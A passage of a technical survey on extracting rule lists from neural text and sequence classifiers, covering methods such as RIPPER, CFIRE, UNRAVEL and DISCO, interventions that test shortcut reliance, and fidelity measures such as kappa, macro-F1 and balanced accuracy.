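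Both programs were built to predict ground-truth labels, which contain mistakes, and pruning keeps them from learning those mistakes. A network that always gives the same output for the same input makes no such random errors. If it outputs "ok" in a few sessions where its usual pattern predicts "alert", pruning may hide this real behaviour. An analyst extracting rules can therefore prune less than someone learning from human labels, though the list will be longer.

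### Paying for each rule

RIPPER's stopping test uses minimum description length, which compares rules by how briefly they let a sender convey the model's outputs to someone who already has the sequences. The message contains the rules and a list of exceptions, and the best rules make the whole message shortest.

In a simplified calculation for the eight sessions, naming one of four event types takes 2 bits, so a rule with two events and one of two outputs takes 5 bits. If the list has only "F then D, alert" and the default, the sender must name session 8 as an exception, which takes 3 bits. Adding "L then R, ok" would add 5 bits and save 3, so the message is shorter without it. With 800 sessions in the same proportions, there would be 100 exceptions, and naming them would take more than 400 bits. The extra rule would still take only 5 bits, so including it would shorten the message. A longer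 rule therefore needs more evidence to be included, but there is no fixed support threshold.

*SEQRET* (Siji, Cüppers and colleagues, 2025) uses description length to find rules within event sequences. The rules have a pattern on each side, such as "*support*, *vector* → *machine*" in abstracts from a machine-learning journal. One version of the program starts with single events and tries adding events that occur unusually often near a rule. It keeps a change only if the description becomes at least 5 bits shorter. *SEQRET* calculates confidence from occurrences, so if the left side appears twice in one sequence and the right side follows it once, the confidence is 0.5. The formula at the start of this section counts each sequence only once.

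The method produces short rule lists. In 60 trials on random sequences, it found no rules in 51 and a single rule in each of the other nine. On one person's log of daily activities, it kept 95 patterns and rules, while two frequency-based miners each returned about two million. It reduced the number of bits needed to encode a steel plant's process logs by 56 percent. The reduction was only 3 percent for journal abstracts and 1 percent for presidential speeches, because few word patterns in ordinary prose are regular enough to save more bits than it takes to describe them.

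Like the frequent-pattern miners, however, SEQRET ignores the model's outputs. The analyst could add the output as a final event in each session, but SEQRET would still mostly describe the users. The calculation above avoids this by counting only the bits needed to encode the outputs.

### Combining explanations of single outputs

The methods so far look for rules over the whole dataset. Another approach is to explain individual outputs first and then merge the explanations.

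Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, produces a rule for one input at a time. It starts with an empty condition, which matches everything, and tests each feature of the input as a possible addition. For each test, it generates altered inputs that still meet the condition and runs the model on them. It adds the feature that best preserves the original output and repeats the process until the rule reaches a chosen precision, such as 90 percent. To describe the model as a whole, the analyst selects a fixed number of these rules that together cover many inputs.

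Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, start from feature weights instead of rules. Their method handles tables of numbers, and for each output it works like this:

1. Collect the inputs for which the model gives that output, and use an attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each one.
2. For each input, keep the features that carry more than 1 percent of the total weight.
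3. Find the closed sets of features that are important together in at least 1 percent of these inputs. This is the unordered counterpart of mining closed sequential patterns.
4. For each set, find the smallest range of values that contains the inputs behind it. If the ranges also take in inputs with other outputs, divide them with a decision tree.
5. Choose rules greedily, each time taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

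Müller and colleagues do this with three attribution methods (KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients) and keep the rules whose predictions most often match the model's on the inputs used to build the rules.

CFIRE was tested on 700 networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. It failed on 13, meaning that it left some class without a rule or had precision no better than chance. Anchors failed on 564 when limited to the same number of rules, largely because it left classes without any. Without that limit, Anchors failed on only 65 and had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than CFIRE on 8 of the 14 datasets, but it needed 2.2 times as many rules as CFIRE on average. CFIRE thus favours short lists that have a rule for every class, while someone who cares more about close agreement with the network may prefer the longer lists from Anchors. CFIRE's average F1 ranged from 0.96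 on a breast-cancer dataset to 0.41 on an artificial one.

The choice of attribution method can change the extracted rules. For one network that predicts whether people will give blood, the LIME rules predict a donation when the last one was recent and the total amount given is between 1,250 and 8,500. The Integrated Gradients rules predict a donation from the amount alone, when it is between 4,625 and 8,500, and use the time since the last donation as a condition for predicting that someone will *not* give. The F1 scores, 0.899 for LIME and 0.895 for Integrated Gradients, give almost no reason to prefer either list, so the analyst would have to test the network on people for whom the two lists disagree.

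CFIRE ignores order because the features in a table have none. Replacing its feature sets with ordered patterns of important words would adapt it to text, and an earlier method did something similar.

### UNRAVEL

UNRAVEL explains recurrent networks that classify text. Sushil, Suster and Daelemans argue in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers* (2021) that a list of important words does not show how the words combine, and that rules mined from text alone often depend too little on the network. UNRAVEL scores words using the network's internals, then learns rules over combinations of those words.

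UNRAVEL first uses gradients to score each word in a text. A word's gradient measures how much the network's output would change if the numbers representing the word changed slightly. UNRAVEL then pools these word scores into scores for skipgrams, which are sequential patterns of words. It keeps the most important skipgrams and groups their scores into levels. PART learns a rule list that uses these levels to predict the network's output.

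Sushil and colleagues created a synthetic dataset for identifying sepsis to evaluate the rules. They also tried UNRAVEL on other clinical data and on sentiment analysis, and report consistently high fidelity and interpretable rules.

A condition in an UNRAVEL rule tests whether a skipgram has a certain level of importance to the network in a given text, not just whether it occurs there. To apply the rule to a new text, one has to run the network and compute the gradients, by which time the network has already given its output. The rules can help a person interpret that output, but they cannot replace the network or predict what it will do.

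The importance scores may also reveal the network's prediction. This is an inference, but the details of the 2018 newsgroup method support it. Sushil and colleagues computed each gradient for the class that the network had predicted, and reduced the result to 1 if the word raised that class's score, −1 if it lowered it, and 0 if the word was absent. One of the resulting rules is "if *circuit* = 1, electronics". Suppose two posts contain "circuit", and the network assigns one to electronics and the other to medicine. The word probably raises the electronics score in the first post, giving a value of 1, and probably lowers the medicine score in the second, giving −1. The rule matches only the first post and so appears to predict the network's output correctly for both, but the values differ because they were computed from different predictions.

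One of Sushil and colleagues' comparisons fits this account. They learned rules for the *true* topics twice, once from the original words and once from gradient signs, this time computing the gradients for the true class. Both lists begin with the rule about "circuit". With the original words, it matches 55 posts, 53 of them about electronics. With the gradient signs, it matches 53, all about electronics. The two exceptions would disappear in this way if "circuit" counted as −1 in posts on other topics. Sushil and colleagues attribute the second list's slightly higher score to the way the network generalises, but a leak of the true class through the gradients would also raise the score.

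If UNRAVEL also computes its gradients for the predicted class, some of its high fidelity could come from the same leak. A simple check would be to relearn the list from the same skipgrams, recording only whether each one is present. A sharp drop in fidelity would mean that the words alone explain the network's outputs much less well than the original score indicated. CFIRE is less prone to this problem because it uses attributions to choose features but bases its conditions on the features' actual values.

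### Phrase rules that run without the network

The earlier method in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) also uses the network's internals, but only while building the rule list. The list can then be applied to new texts without running the network.

An LSTM processes words one at a time and updates a set of stored numbers, called the cell state, after each. Its score for class *i*, before scaling the scores into probabilities, is an exponential that Murdoch and Szlam split exactly into one factor per word:

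exp(*W*ᵢ*h*) = *β*ᵢ₁ × *β*ᵢ₂ × … × *β*ᵢ_T

Here *h* is the network's state after the last of *T* words, and *W*ᵢ holds the weights for class *i*. Each *β* depends on how the cell state changed at a given word, and a value above 1 means the word raised the score for the class. A refined version also accounts for later words that make the network discard what it stored earlier.

To score a phrase for "positive", Murdoch and Szlam multiply the factors of its words, average the product over all occurrences of the phrase, and divide by the same average for "negative". They consider only runs of adjacent words with factors above 1.1, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. They then put the phrases, which are one to five words long, in a single list ordered by score. To classify a new text, a program goes down the list and gives the output attached to the first phrase it finds in the text.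 Top phrases for positive restaurant reviews include "hidden gem" and "definitely come back again".

On these Yelp reviews, the refined phrase list labelled 86.5 percent correctly and the LSTM 95.3 percent. On sentences from film reviews, the figures were 76.2 and 87.3 percent. A list built from gradients did much worse, with 65.0 percent on Yelp. These figures are accuracies, but with only two classes they also limit the fidelity, which is how often the list and the LSTM agree. On Yelp, the two would agree on 81.8 percent of reviews if they never mislabelled the same one, and on 91.2 percent if the list mislabelled every review that the LSTM did. The same reasoning gives a much wider range for the film sentences, from 63.5 to 88.9 percent.

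Such short phrases can miss context that changes their meaning. The list wrongly classifies one sentence as positive because it contains "witty dialogue", though the sentence complains about how the film treats that dialogue. It wrongly classifies another as negative because of the word "mess", though the full phrase is "a big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". The LSTM classifies both correctly. A phrase of adjacent words cannot express "*mess*, unless *gorgeous* comes before it", and sorting phrases by their average score does not search for such exceptions. A gapped pattern such as "*gorgeous*, later *mess*", placed above "*mess*" in the list, could handle this exception. Finding it requires enough texts that contain both words and a learner that examines the shorter rule's errors.

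## Testing whether the model relies on a pattern

Every score so far is based on how often a pattern and an output occur together. Suppose 100 film reviews contain the phrase "was supposed to be" and a classifier outputs "negative" for 85 of them. The phrase contains no criticism, but people often write it when a film has let them down, as in "this was supposed to be a comedy". The same reviews tend to include words like "dull" and "waste". The classifier could produce these 85 outputs by responding to the phrase, or by ignoring it and responding to "dull" and "waste". The phrase has the same confidence and NPMI in both cases, so these scores can't distinguish them, even with more reviews of the same sort.

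The two classifiers differ on a review such as "I was supposed to be asleep by ten, but I watched it twice". The classifier that responds to the phrase outputs "negative", and the other outputs "positive". Wang and Culotta give a similar example in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. The name "Spielberg" is associated with positive reviews although it expresses no praise, so a classifier that relied on it would tend to label negative reviews of his films as positive.

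### Changing the input

An intervention is a deliberate change to the input, followed by another run of the model. The analyst can change everything except the pattern, remove only the pattern, or reorder the items.

The eight user sessions from earlier contain some of these comparisons. Session 6 is session 3 in reverse, and removing either the login or the reset from session 8 gives a session that produces an alert. But the table doesn't show whether the login has to come before the reset, as the rule "L then R" implies. The analyst would have to run the network on new sessions such as FRLD to find out.

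In mined data, the share *P*(*y* | *s*) averages the model's outputs over the contexts in which people happened to use the pattern *s*. An intervention estimates *P*(*y* | do(*s*)), the average when somebody puts *s* into contexts chosen without regard to it. If other words explain the correlation, the two averages differ. A simple measure of the pattern's effect is

effect(*s*, *y*) = average over contexts *c* of [ *P*_M(*y* | *c* with *s*) − *P*_M(*y* | *c*) ]

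where *P*_M is the probability that the model assigns to the output.

### How DISCO tests a phrase

DISCO, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most direct application of sequence mining to a trained text classifier. Smit (2023) had earlier investigated, in a bachelor's thesis, whether a frequent-sequence miner could find shortcuts in a fact-checking model. DISCO adds an intervention. Once DESQ and the NPMI filter have supplied the candidates, it works like this:

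1. Take a pattern out of a training text and run the classifier on what remains. Keep the remainder as a *neutral context* if the two classes get nearly equal probabilities.
2. Put the candidate phrase into many of these contexts.
3. Average the probability of the candidate's output over the resulting texts.
4. Keep the rule if the average is above 0.7.

In the earlier example of book and film reviews, Zhang and colleagues combine "this book" with contexts such as "is on the table" and "was played in the cinema". If the classifier still mostly outputs "positive", the phrase causes that output.

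For BERT, the candidates shrank as follows:

| Dataset | Frequent patterns | Passed NPMI | Passed the intervention | Share of NPMI survivors that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 | 68% |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 | 25% |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 | 98% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 | 97% |

On SST-2, three out of four phrases that correlated with an output failed the test, so a rule list built on correlation alone would have been mostly wrong about what affects the classifier's output. On MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER, almost all the phrases passed. BERT may rely on nearly all of those patterns, but the test may also be too easy. One MultiRC rule predicts "false" when the query has a question mark and the text contains "of the world trade center". To test it, DISCO put the phrase into a passage about flood plains. On MultiRC, BERT judges whether an answer fits a text,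 and it might output "false" for any passage with an unrelated phrase in the middle. Inserting phrases that have no correlation with "false" and counting how many also exceed 0.7 would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

The neutral contexts also make the test easier to pass, because a phrase can tip an undecided text without being strong enough to overturn a clear review. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.85 to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If effects add up on that scale, as they do in the simplest classifiers, an equally large negative effect would only lower a review's probability of being positive from 0.95 to 0.89.

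A phrase that passes is not necessarily a mistake either. "The best movie" should make a classifier more likely to output "positive". Zhang and colleagues call every surviving pattern a shortcut and leave it to people to decide which are bad reasons. Some clearly are. BERT treated "this film" as negative on Movies, while SBERT, a BERT variant, treated it as positive on SST-2. (The Movies rule is puzzling for another reason, since the stated minimum length for that dataset was four tokens.)

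The biggest weakness is that the spliced phrase rarely fits a context that once held a different one. To test "because he's", DISCO ran BERT on a sentence beginning "while because he's laughing at the movie, terrance and phillip cuss". Another test sentence begins "i was supposed to be when or how this movie will be released". A third reads "generic slasher-movie nonsense, this film s not without style", where the stray "s" suggests that the inserted phrase replaced most of "but it's". If so, the edit also removed the "but" that turns the sentence from insult to partial praise, and that loss could affect the output as much as the new words do. The classifiers may respond differently to real reviews. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reusing contexts limits the test.

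### Planted phrases

One way to test an extraction method is to deliberately give a model a shortcut and see whether the method finds it. Zhang and colleagues put made-up phrases at the start of training texts. "The following comment is" appeared mainly in negative reviews and "this review is crawled" in positive ones. Other phrases were incoherent, such as "ike hurricane october precipitation". Planted phrases appeared in 20 or 80 percent of the texts (the contamination rate), and 60 or 90 percent of those texts had the phrase's main label (the bias).

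With both settings high, DISCO found the planted phrases on every dataset except SST-2. High bias helped more than high contamination. A rough calculation suggests one reason. Assume two equally common labels, one planted phrase for each, and a model whose outputs match its training labels. The NPMI of a planted phrase is then:

| Contamination | Bias | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.06 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.13 |
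| 20% | 90% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.58 |

A phrase with weak bias gets a low NPMI score even if it is very common, so the filter may discard it before the intervention. But the model is also less likely to rely on a weakly biased phrase, and if it doesn't, returning nothing is correct. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because planting a phrase does not guarantee that the model learns it. Zhang and colleagues cite DISCO's faithfulness as evidence that the models learned the phrases, but the experiment was supposed to test that faithfulness.

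Their account of the effect on performance is inconsistent. In the abstract, they write that DISCO found all the planted shortcuts on MultiRC, "resulting in an 18.8% regression in model performance". In the results section, they cite charts of all four settings and conclude that the phrases had "minimal effect on test performance", without mentioning the 18.8 percent figure. Both statements could be true if performance fell in only one setting, or only on texts that contained the planted phrases, but the paper does not say so. Until someone explains the 18.8 percent figure, it is best not to use it as evidence.

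Stable test performance would be weak evidence that the model ignores the planted phrases. The test texts contained none, so a model that followed such a phrase whenever it appeared would still do well. A direct check is to add the "negative" phrase to positive test reviews and count how many outputs change.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) had already checked whether models relied on a pattern by planting rules in the training data. One rule depended on the order of two new vocabulary tokens, here called A and B. The label was 0 if A came before B and 1 if B came before A. Neither token alone indicated the label, and some ordinary training texts contained just one of them. BERT and LSTM models trained on both ordinary and planted examples got at least 99.7 percent of the planted test examples right, across this and two simpler kinds of rule. Models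 trained without the planted examples got 50 percent, so only the planted rule could explain the difference.

These models can be used to test a sequence miner because the correct patterns are known. They are "A then B" and "B then A", which produce opposite outputs. The two tokens could be as many as 50 positions apart, so DISCO, when set to use only adjacent words, would detect only the few pairs that happened to be next to each other.

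### Agreement with LIME and with people

Zhang and colleagues also compared their rules with LIME, one of CFIRE's attribution methods. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, runs the model on each version, and fits a weighted sum that gives every word an importance score. If a rule is faithful, its words should rank near the top. For the final rules, agreement with LIME averaged 0.91 on Movies, 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.90 on MultiRC, where the maximum is 1.

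These figures are less impressive than they look, because the measure weights each word by its own importance, so including an unimportant word in a rule lowers the score very little. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, a text has three words, *a*, *b* and *c*, with importance scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A rule that uses *a* and *b* gets an agreement score of 0.89, even though *a* is the least important word in the text.

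The scores also hardly changed when the intervention removed candidates, rising slightly on two datasets and falling slightly on Movies. Rules that had passed only the NPMI filter scored 0.92, 0.84 and 0.89 on the same datasets. If the intervention had removed patterns that BERT ignores, and LIME could detect such patterns, agreement should have risen clearly.

LIME is an approximation, and a weaker one for ordered patterns. When Bastings and colleagues used LIME on BERT to find a single planted token, the top-ranked word was correct at least 98 percent of the time with the best settings. For ordered pairs, only 71 to 78 percent of the top two words belonged to the pair. A method based on the size of the gradient scored 96 percent or more for ordered pairs on BERT, but only about half on the LSTM. Checking a rule against LIME therefore compares one estimate with another, and the two can share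 an error because both DISCO and LIME rely on the model's response to damaged text.

A second comparison used ExPred, which must be trained on human-marked passages. Agreement was lower, between 0.70 and 0.82. Even a high score would partly reflect what people consider important, which may differ from what BERT relies on.

Finally, four machine-learning developers judged whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning incomprehensible or implausible for the task. Zhang and colleagues measured the developers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa was 1 on MultiRC and at least 0.54 for BERT and SBERT on CLIMATE-FEVER, but −0.041 for the LSTM on SST-2.

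Differences between the rules explain much of this spread. MultiRC produced patterns like "? I!", which nobody would defend. The LSTM on SST-2 produced "*n't*, negative", which people can reasonably disagree about because negation is relevant to sentiment. The developers were judging whether the rules were plausible, so all four could agree that a rule was absurd even if the model did not rely on it.

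### Natural edits and known answers

A better test would use text that reads naturally, remove patterns as well as insert them, and include planted rules that the model demonstrably follows. Work from 2025 and 2026 includes most of these features, but they are spread across separate studies, none of which applies them to mined sequences with gaps.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted shortcuts without breaking any sentences. They found the actors' names in film reviews and replaced some of them, so that one name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews, and tested it on about 10,000 new reviews in three versions each:

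| True label | Accuracy with original name | With the "positive" name | With the "negative" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Swapping in a name associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. Nothing else in the review changed, so the name must be the cause. The planted names appeared in only 0.3 percent of the training reviews, or about 70 texts, so a miner with a minimum support of 1 percent would have discarded them despite their large effect. When the names appeared in 1 percent of the reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even when a name occurred in only 0.1 percent of the reviews, and only 80 percent of those had the label associated with it, accuracy fell by 4 points.

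Names are easy to swap. For other patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model as the editor. Their patterns are short programs that a language model proposes, such as a check for negation words, but the same test could be applied to a mined phrase:

1. GPT-4o makes a minimal edit that removes the pattern and keeps the correct answer the same.
2. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the correct answer has not changed. Rejected edits go back for another try.
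3. The classifier runs on the original and the edited text. The pattern counts as relied on if the probability of its output falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

They tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant, using MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, the test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For example, removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so counting patterns in that data could not have predicted the difference.

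A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 5 had changed the correct answer at least slightly, as when "never" became "rarely". If a classifier rightly changed its output on one edit in ten, that alone could produce an average fall of several points, and the confirmed falls are only 7 to 15 points. But faulty edits probably do not explain BERT's response to the three patterns specific to it, because RoBERTa's outputs barely changed on the same edited sentences.

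The pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had the strongest correlation of the ten, but it was the only one that failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as a sign that correlation does not guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because the result is inconclusive. They had only 27 usable pairs, and the average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns they confirmed.

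Their results on sentiment show that deletion and insertion can measure different things. They tested 13 patterns made of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", and BERT relied on none of them by their criterion, with an average change of less than 1 point. But the editor had to preserve the verdict of the review, so it would have to replace "excellent" with other praise or leave enough praise elsewhere. The result therefore means that BERT does not need that particular word, but the word may still have an effect, and "excellent" might well pass DISCO's test. The stricter test is useful for finding shortcuts, but a set of rules meant to describe the model's outputs should still include "excellent, positive".

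Deleting a cue can also fail to show that the model relies on it if the text contains another cue that is enough on its own. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which removing one of two such cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large drop, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay planted rules of known form in language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Measuring effects in log-odds rather than probability was better for finding pairs of cues where either was enough, but worse for finding pairs where the model needed both. An analyst who does not know which kind of rule to expect should measure effects in both log-odds and probability.

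Removing all the cues at once avoids the problem but makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava do this by default when several patterns occur in one text, and they note that the measured change is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. In BERT's classification of toxic comments, removing interjections together with other patterns lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect.

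Testing by insertion requires fluent text around a fixed phrase. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite selected words of a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The rewrite can either preserve the sentence's apparent label or push it towards the opposite one. In the film-review example at the start of this section, the second option could produce fluent, favourable reviews that contain "was supposed to be". If the classifier outputs "negative" for many of these, but not for the same reviews without the phrase, it relies on the phrase.

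Mihaila and colleagues used their method to score words in single texts, and evaluated the scores by comparing them with words that people had marked as important. They used 150 texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. A method that exposed a shortcut would do worse in such a comparison, because people do not mark "was supposed to be" as a reason to dislike a film.

The benchmark *LIBERTy* (2026) uses a more suitable standard. It changes one concept in a causal model of a text, generates the altered text, and records how the classifier's output changes. It compares an explanation of a single output with the effect for that text, and a global explanation with the average effect across the population. A rule list is a global explanation, so its rules should be compared with that average effect.

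## Measuring how closely the rules match the model

A rule list can consist entirely of patterns that the model relies on and still often give a different output from the model, because patterns are missing or the rules are in a bad order. The finished list therefore needs a measurement of its own. As a formula, fidelity is the probability that the rules and the model agree on an input:

fidelity = *P*(*R*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)), with *x* drawn from *D*

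*R* is the rule list, *M* is the model, and *D* is the distribution of inputs (which inputs occur and how often). In practice, the analyst draws a sample from *D*, runs both *M* and *R* on it, and reports the share of inputs on which their outputs match.

Papers often use other formulas for "fidelity". *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as an error, so lower is better, and *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), a paper on UNRAVEL, uses the word for macro-F1. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no agreed standard. A fidelity of 0.86 in one paper can be compared with 0.91 in another only if both papers measured the same thing.

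### Two rules with the same fidelity

Two rule lists, each with one rule and the default "ok", can be compared with the network on the same eight user sessions. The gapped rule outputs "alert" if a failed password comes anywhere before a download. The adjacent rule does so only if the failed password comes directly before the download. Each list agrees with the network on seven of the eight sessions. The gapped list differs from the network on LFRD, where the network outputs "ok", and the adjacent list differs on FRD, where the network outputs "alert".

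| Measure | Gapped rule | Adjacent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Coverage | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Precision of the rule | 4/5 | 3/3 |
| Recall of the network's alerts | 4/4 | 3/4 |

Cohen's kappa corrects fidelity for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of outputs were unrelated but kept their frequencies. The network outputs "alert" for 4 of the 8 sessions and the gapped rule for 5, so *p*ₑ is (4/8 × 5/8) + (4/8 × 3/8), or 1/2. Kappa is then (7/8 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 0.75.

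Precision is like a rule's confidence but counts only the inputs that the rule decides, leaving out those that earlier rules in the list have already matched. Recall is the share of the inputs with a given model output for which the list gives that output too. The F1 score combines the two for one output:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each output. The gapped rule has an F1 score of 0.89 for "alert" and 0.86 for "ok", while the adjacent rule has 0.86 for "alert" and 0.89 for "ok".

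Fidelity, kappa and macro-F1 therefore cannot distinguish the two lists, but precision and recall can. The gapped rule finds all of the network's alerts and adds one that the network does not give, while the adjacent rule misses one of the network's alerts and adds none.

Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one non-default rule matches. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) computes coverage for single rules on held-out inputs, along with precision, the share of a rule's matched inputs for which the model gives the rule's output. If a rule matches no held-out input, its coverage is zero and its precision is undefined, so the test provides no evidence for the rule.

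Coverage also helps explain low fidelity. *CORTEX* (2025) compares several rule extractors, including REFNE and RxREN, on the page_blocks dataset. REFNE's rules covered 35 percent of inputs and had a fidelity of 34 percent. If unmatched inputs counted as disagreements, the rules agreed with the model on about 97 percent of the inputs they covered, and their main flaw was the lack of a default rule for the rest. RxREN's rules covered practically every input but had a fidelity of 11 percent, so they usually disagreed with the model. Having many rules does not guarantee high coverage. On an abalone dataset, REFNE produced about 3,500 rules that covered 49 percent of inputs, while CORTEX's own method covered all of them with about 42 rules.

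### When the model rarely gives one of its outputs

If a model outputs "alert" for 2 percent of inputs and "ok" for the rest, an empty rule list that defaults to "ok" agrees with the model on 98 percent of inputs, although it contains no information about what triggers an alert.

A list with some rules can disagree with the model as often as the empty list does. In this example, the model gives 20 alerts on 1,000 inputs, so the empty list disagrees with it 20 times. The rules find 15 of those alerts but also flag 15 inputs for which the model outputs "ok". The 5 missed alerts and 15 false ones also make 20 disagreements.

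| Measure | Empty list | List with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 98% | 98% |
| Coverage, if every rule outputs "alert" | 0% | 3% |
| Precision for "alert" | undefined | 50% |
| Recall for "alert" | 0% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each output. Like macro-F1, it gives the 20 alerts as much weight as the 980 other inputs.

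Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, faced this problem with data on small Italian companies, where only 1.4 percent of yearly records preceded a bankruptcy. Their model was XGBoost, a collection of decision trees rather than a neural network. They began with 120 rule lists and repeatedly altered and recombined them, favouring lists that matched the model and used features that were important to its predictions. Every rule predicted bankruptcy, and companies that matched no rule were predicted to survive. Plain agreement could have favoured lists that predict hardly any bankruptcies, so they measured fidelity by balanced accuracy, which averaged 0.856, compared with 0.832 for an earlier method.

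It is hard to tell from the average of 0.856 how often the rules and the model agree. Fidelity depends on how unbalanced the model's outputs are, and these can be much less unbalanced than the labels. Fabbretti and colleagues set XGBoost's threshold to do well on both classes, and its balanced accuracy on the true labels was 0.90. If it was right for about 90 percent of each class, it flagged about 11 percent of all records, and an empty list of rules would have agreed with it on 89 percent. If the rules matched 85.6 percent of each of XGBoost's outputs, they agreed with it on 85.6 percent of records, less often than the empty list would have. XGBoost would also have flagged fewer than half of the records that the rules flagged. The real split between the two outputs may be different, but we can't rule this one out from the average alone.

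### Comparing the rules with a baseline

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds the comparison with a simple predictor into the score. The original formula uses squared differences between probabilities. For plain outputs, the same idea gives:

skill = 1 − (1 − fidelity of the rules) / (1 − fidelity of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative value means the rules do worse. On the eight sessions, always answering "ok" matches the network half the time, so both one-rule lists have a skill of 0.75.

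The formula makes some high scores look less impressive. On page_blocks, CORTEX reports a fidelity of 0.936 for TREPAN and 0.979 for its own method. In a two-class version of what appears to be the same dataset, the larger class makes up about 90 percent of records. If the network also gives its most common output about 90 percent of the time, TREPAN removes only about a third of the disagreements left by an empty list, and CORTEX's method removes about four fifths.

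The scores for each output are still needed alongside skill. In the example with 20 alerts, the list with rules has a skill of 0 because it disagrees with the model as often as the empty list does. But someone who wants to know what triggers alerts would learn more from the list with rules than from the empty one.

A stronger baseline is a rule list of similar length learned from the true labels without using the model. If the model is right on 95 percent of inputs and the list on 90 percent, they must agree on at least 85 percent because both are usually right. A fidelity of 87 percent would then be little evidence that the extracted rules capture anything specific to this model.

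Random rules can serve as a baseline too. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) studied explanations of image classifiers in terms of visual concepts. They replaced the concepts with random ones and checked whether the faithfulness score fell, as it should. Earlier measures failed this check. A rule list can be tested in the same way, by replacing each pattern with a random one of similar support and measuring fidelity again. If the score barely changes, most of the fidelity comes from the default prediction.

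### Probabilities and the number of rules

Many models give a probability along with their output. As Burger points out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same output, so plain fidelity ignores the difference between them. To compare probabilities, each rule needs one of its own. A natural choice is the average of the model's probabilities over the mining sequences that the rule decides. The analyst can then average the squared difference (*p* − *q*)² over the test inputs, where *p* is the model's probability for an output and *q* is the rule's. *ExplainReduce* uses the squared Hellinger distance, which sums over all the possible outputs:

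*H*² = ½ Σ (√*p* − √*q*)²

Suppose a rule gives "alert" a probability of 1. If the model gives it 0.99, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.005. If the model gives it 0.51, the distance is 0.29, even though "alert" is the model's most likely output in both cases.

Obregon (2026) found in *RCProb* that rules with good fidelity can still give poor probabilities. The study extracted rule lists from random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on 23 datasets. The lists from an existing method, RuleCOSI+, agreed with the forests on 91 percent of held-out records, but 73 percent of their rules gave a probability of exactly 1. Their log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.90, compared with 0.30 for the forests. RCProb makes the probabilities less extreme and adjusts those of rarely matched rules towards the forest's estimates. This lowered the log-loss to 0.44 with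 almost no change in fidelity.

Obregon compared the rules' probabilities with the true labels, so the log-loss does not measure how closely they match the forest's probabilities. But a forest averages many trees and is less likely to give a probability of exactly 1, so the rules probably overstated the forest's confidence as well.

The overconfidence was worst for rules that rarely applied. When a RuleCOSI+ rule decided fewer than ten held-out records, its probability was on average 0.19 higher than the share of those records it got right. An analyst can check for the same problem by comparing each rule's precision on the mining data with its precision on new data.

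The results for random forests also show how fidelity varies with the length of the list:

| Method | Average number of rules | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| inTrees | 14.9 | 0.88 |
| RCProb | 20.0 | 0.92 |
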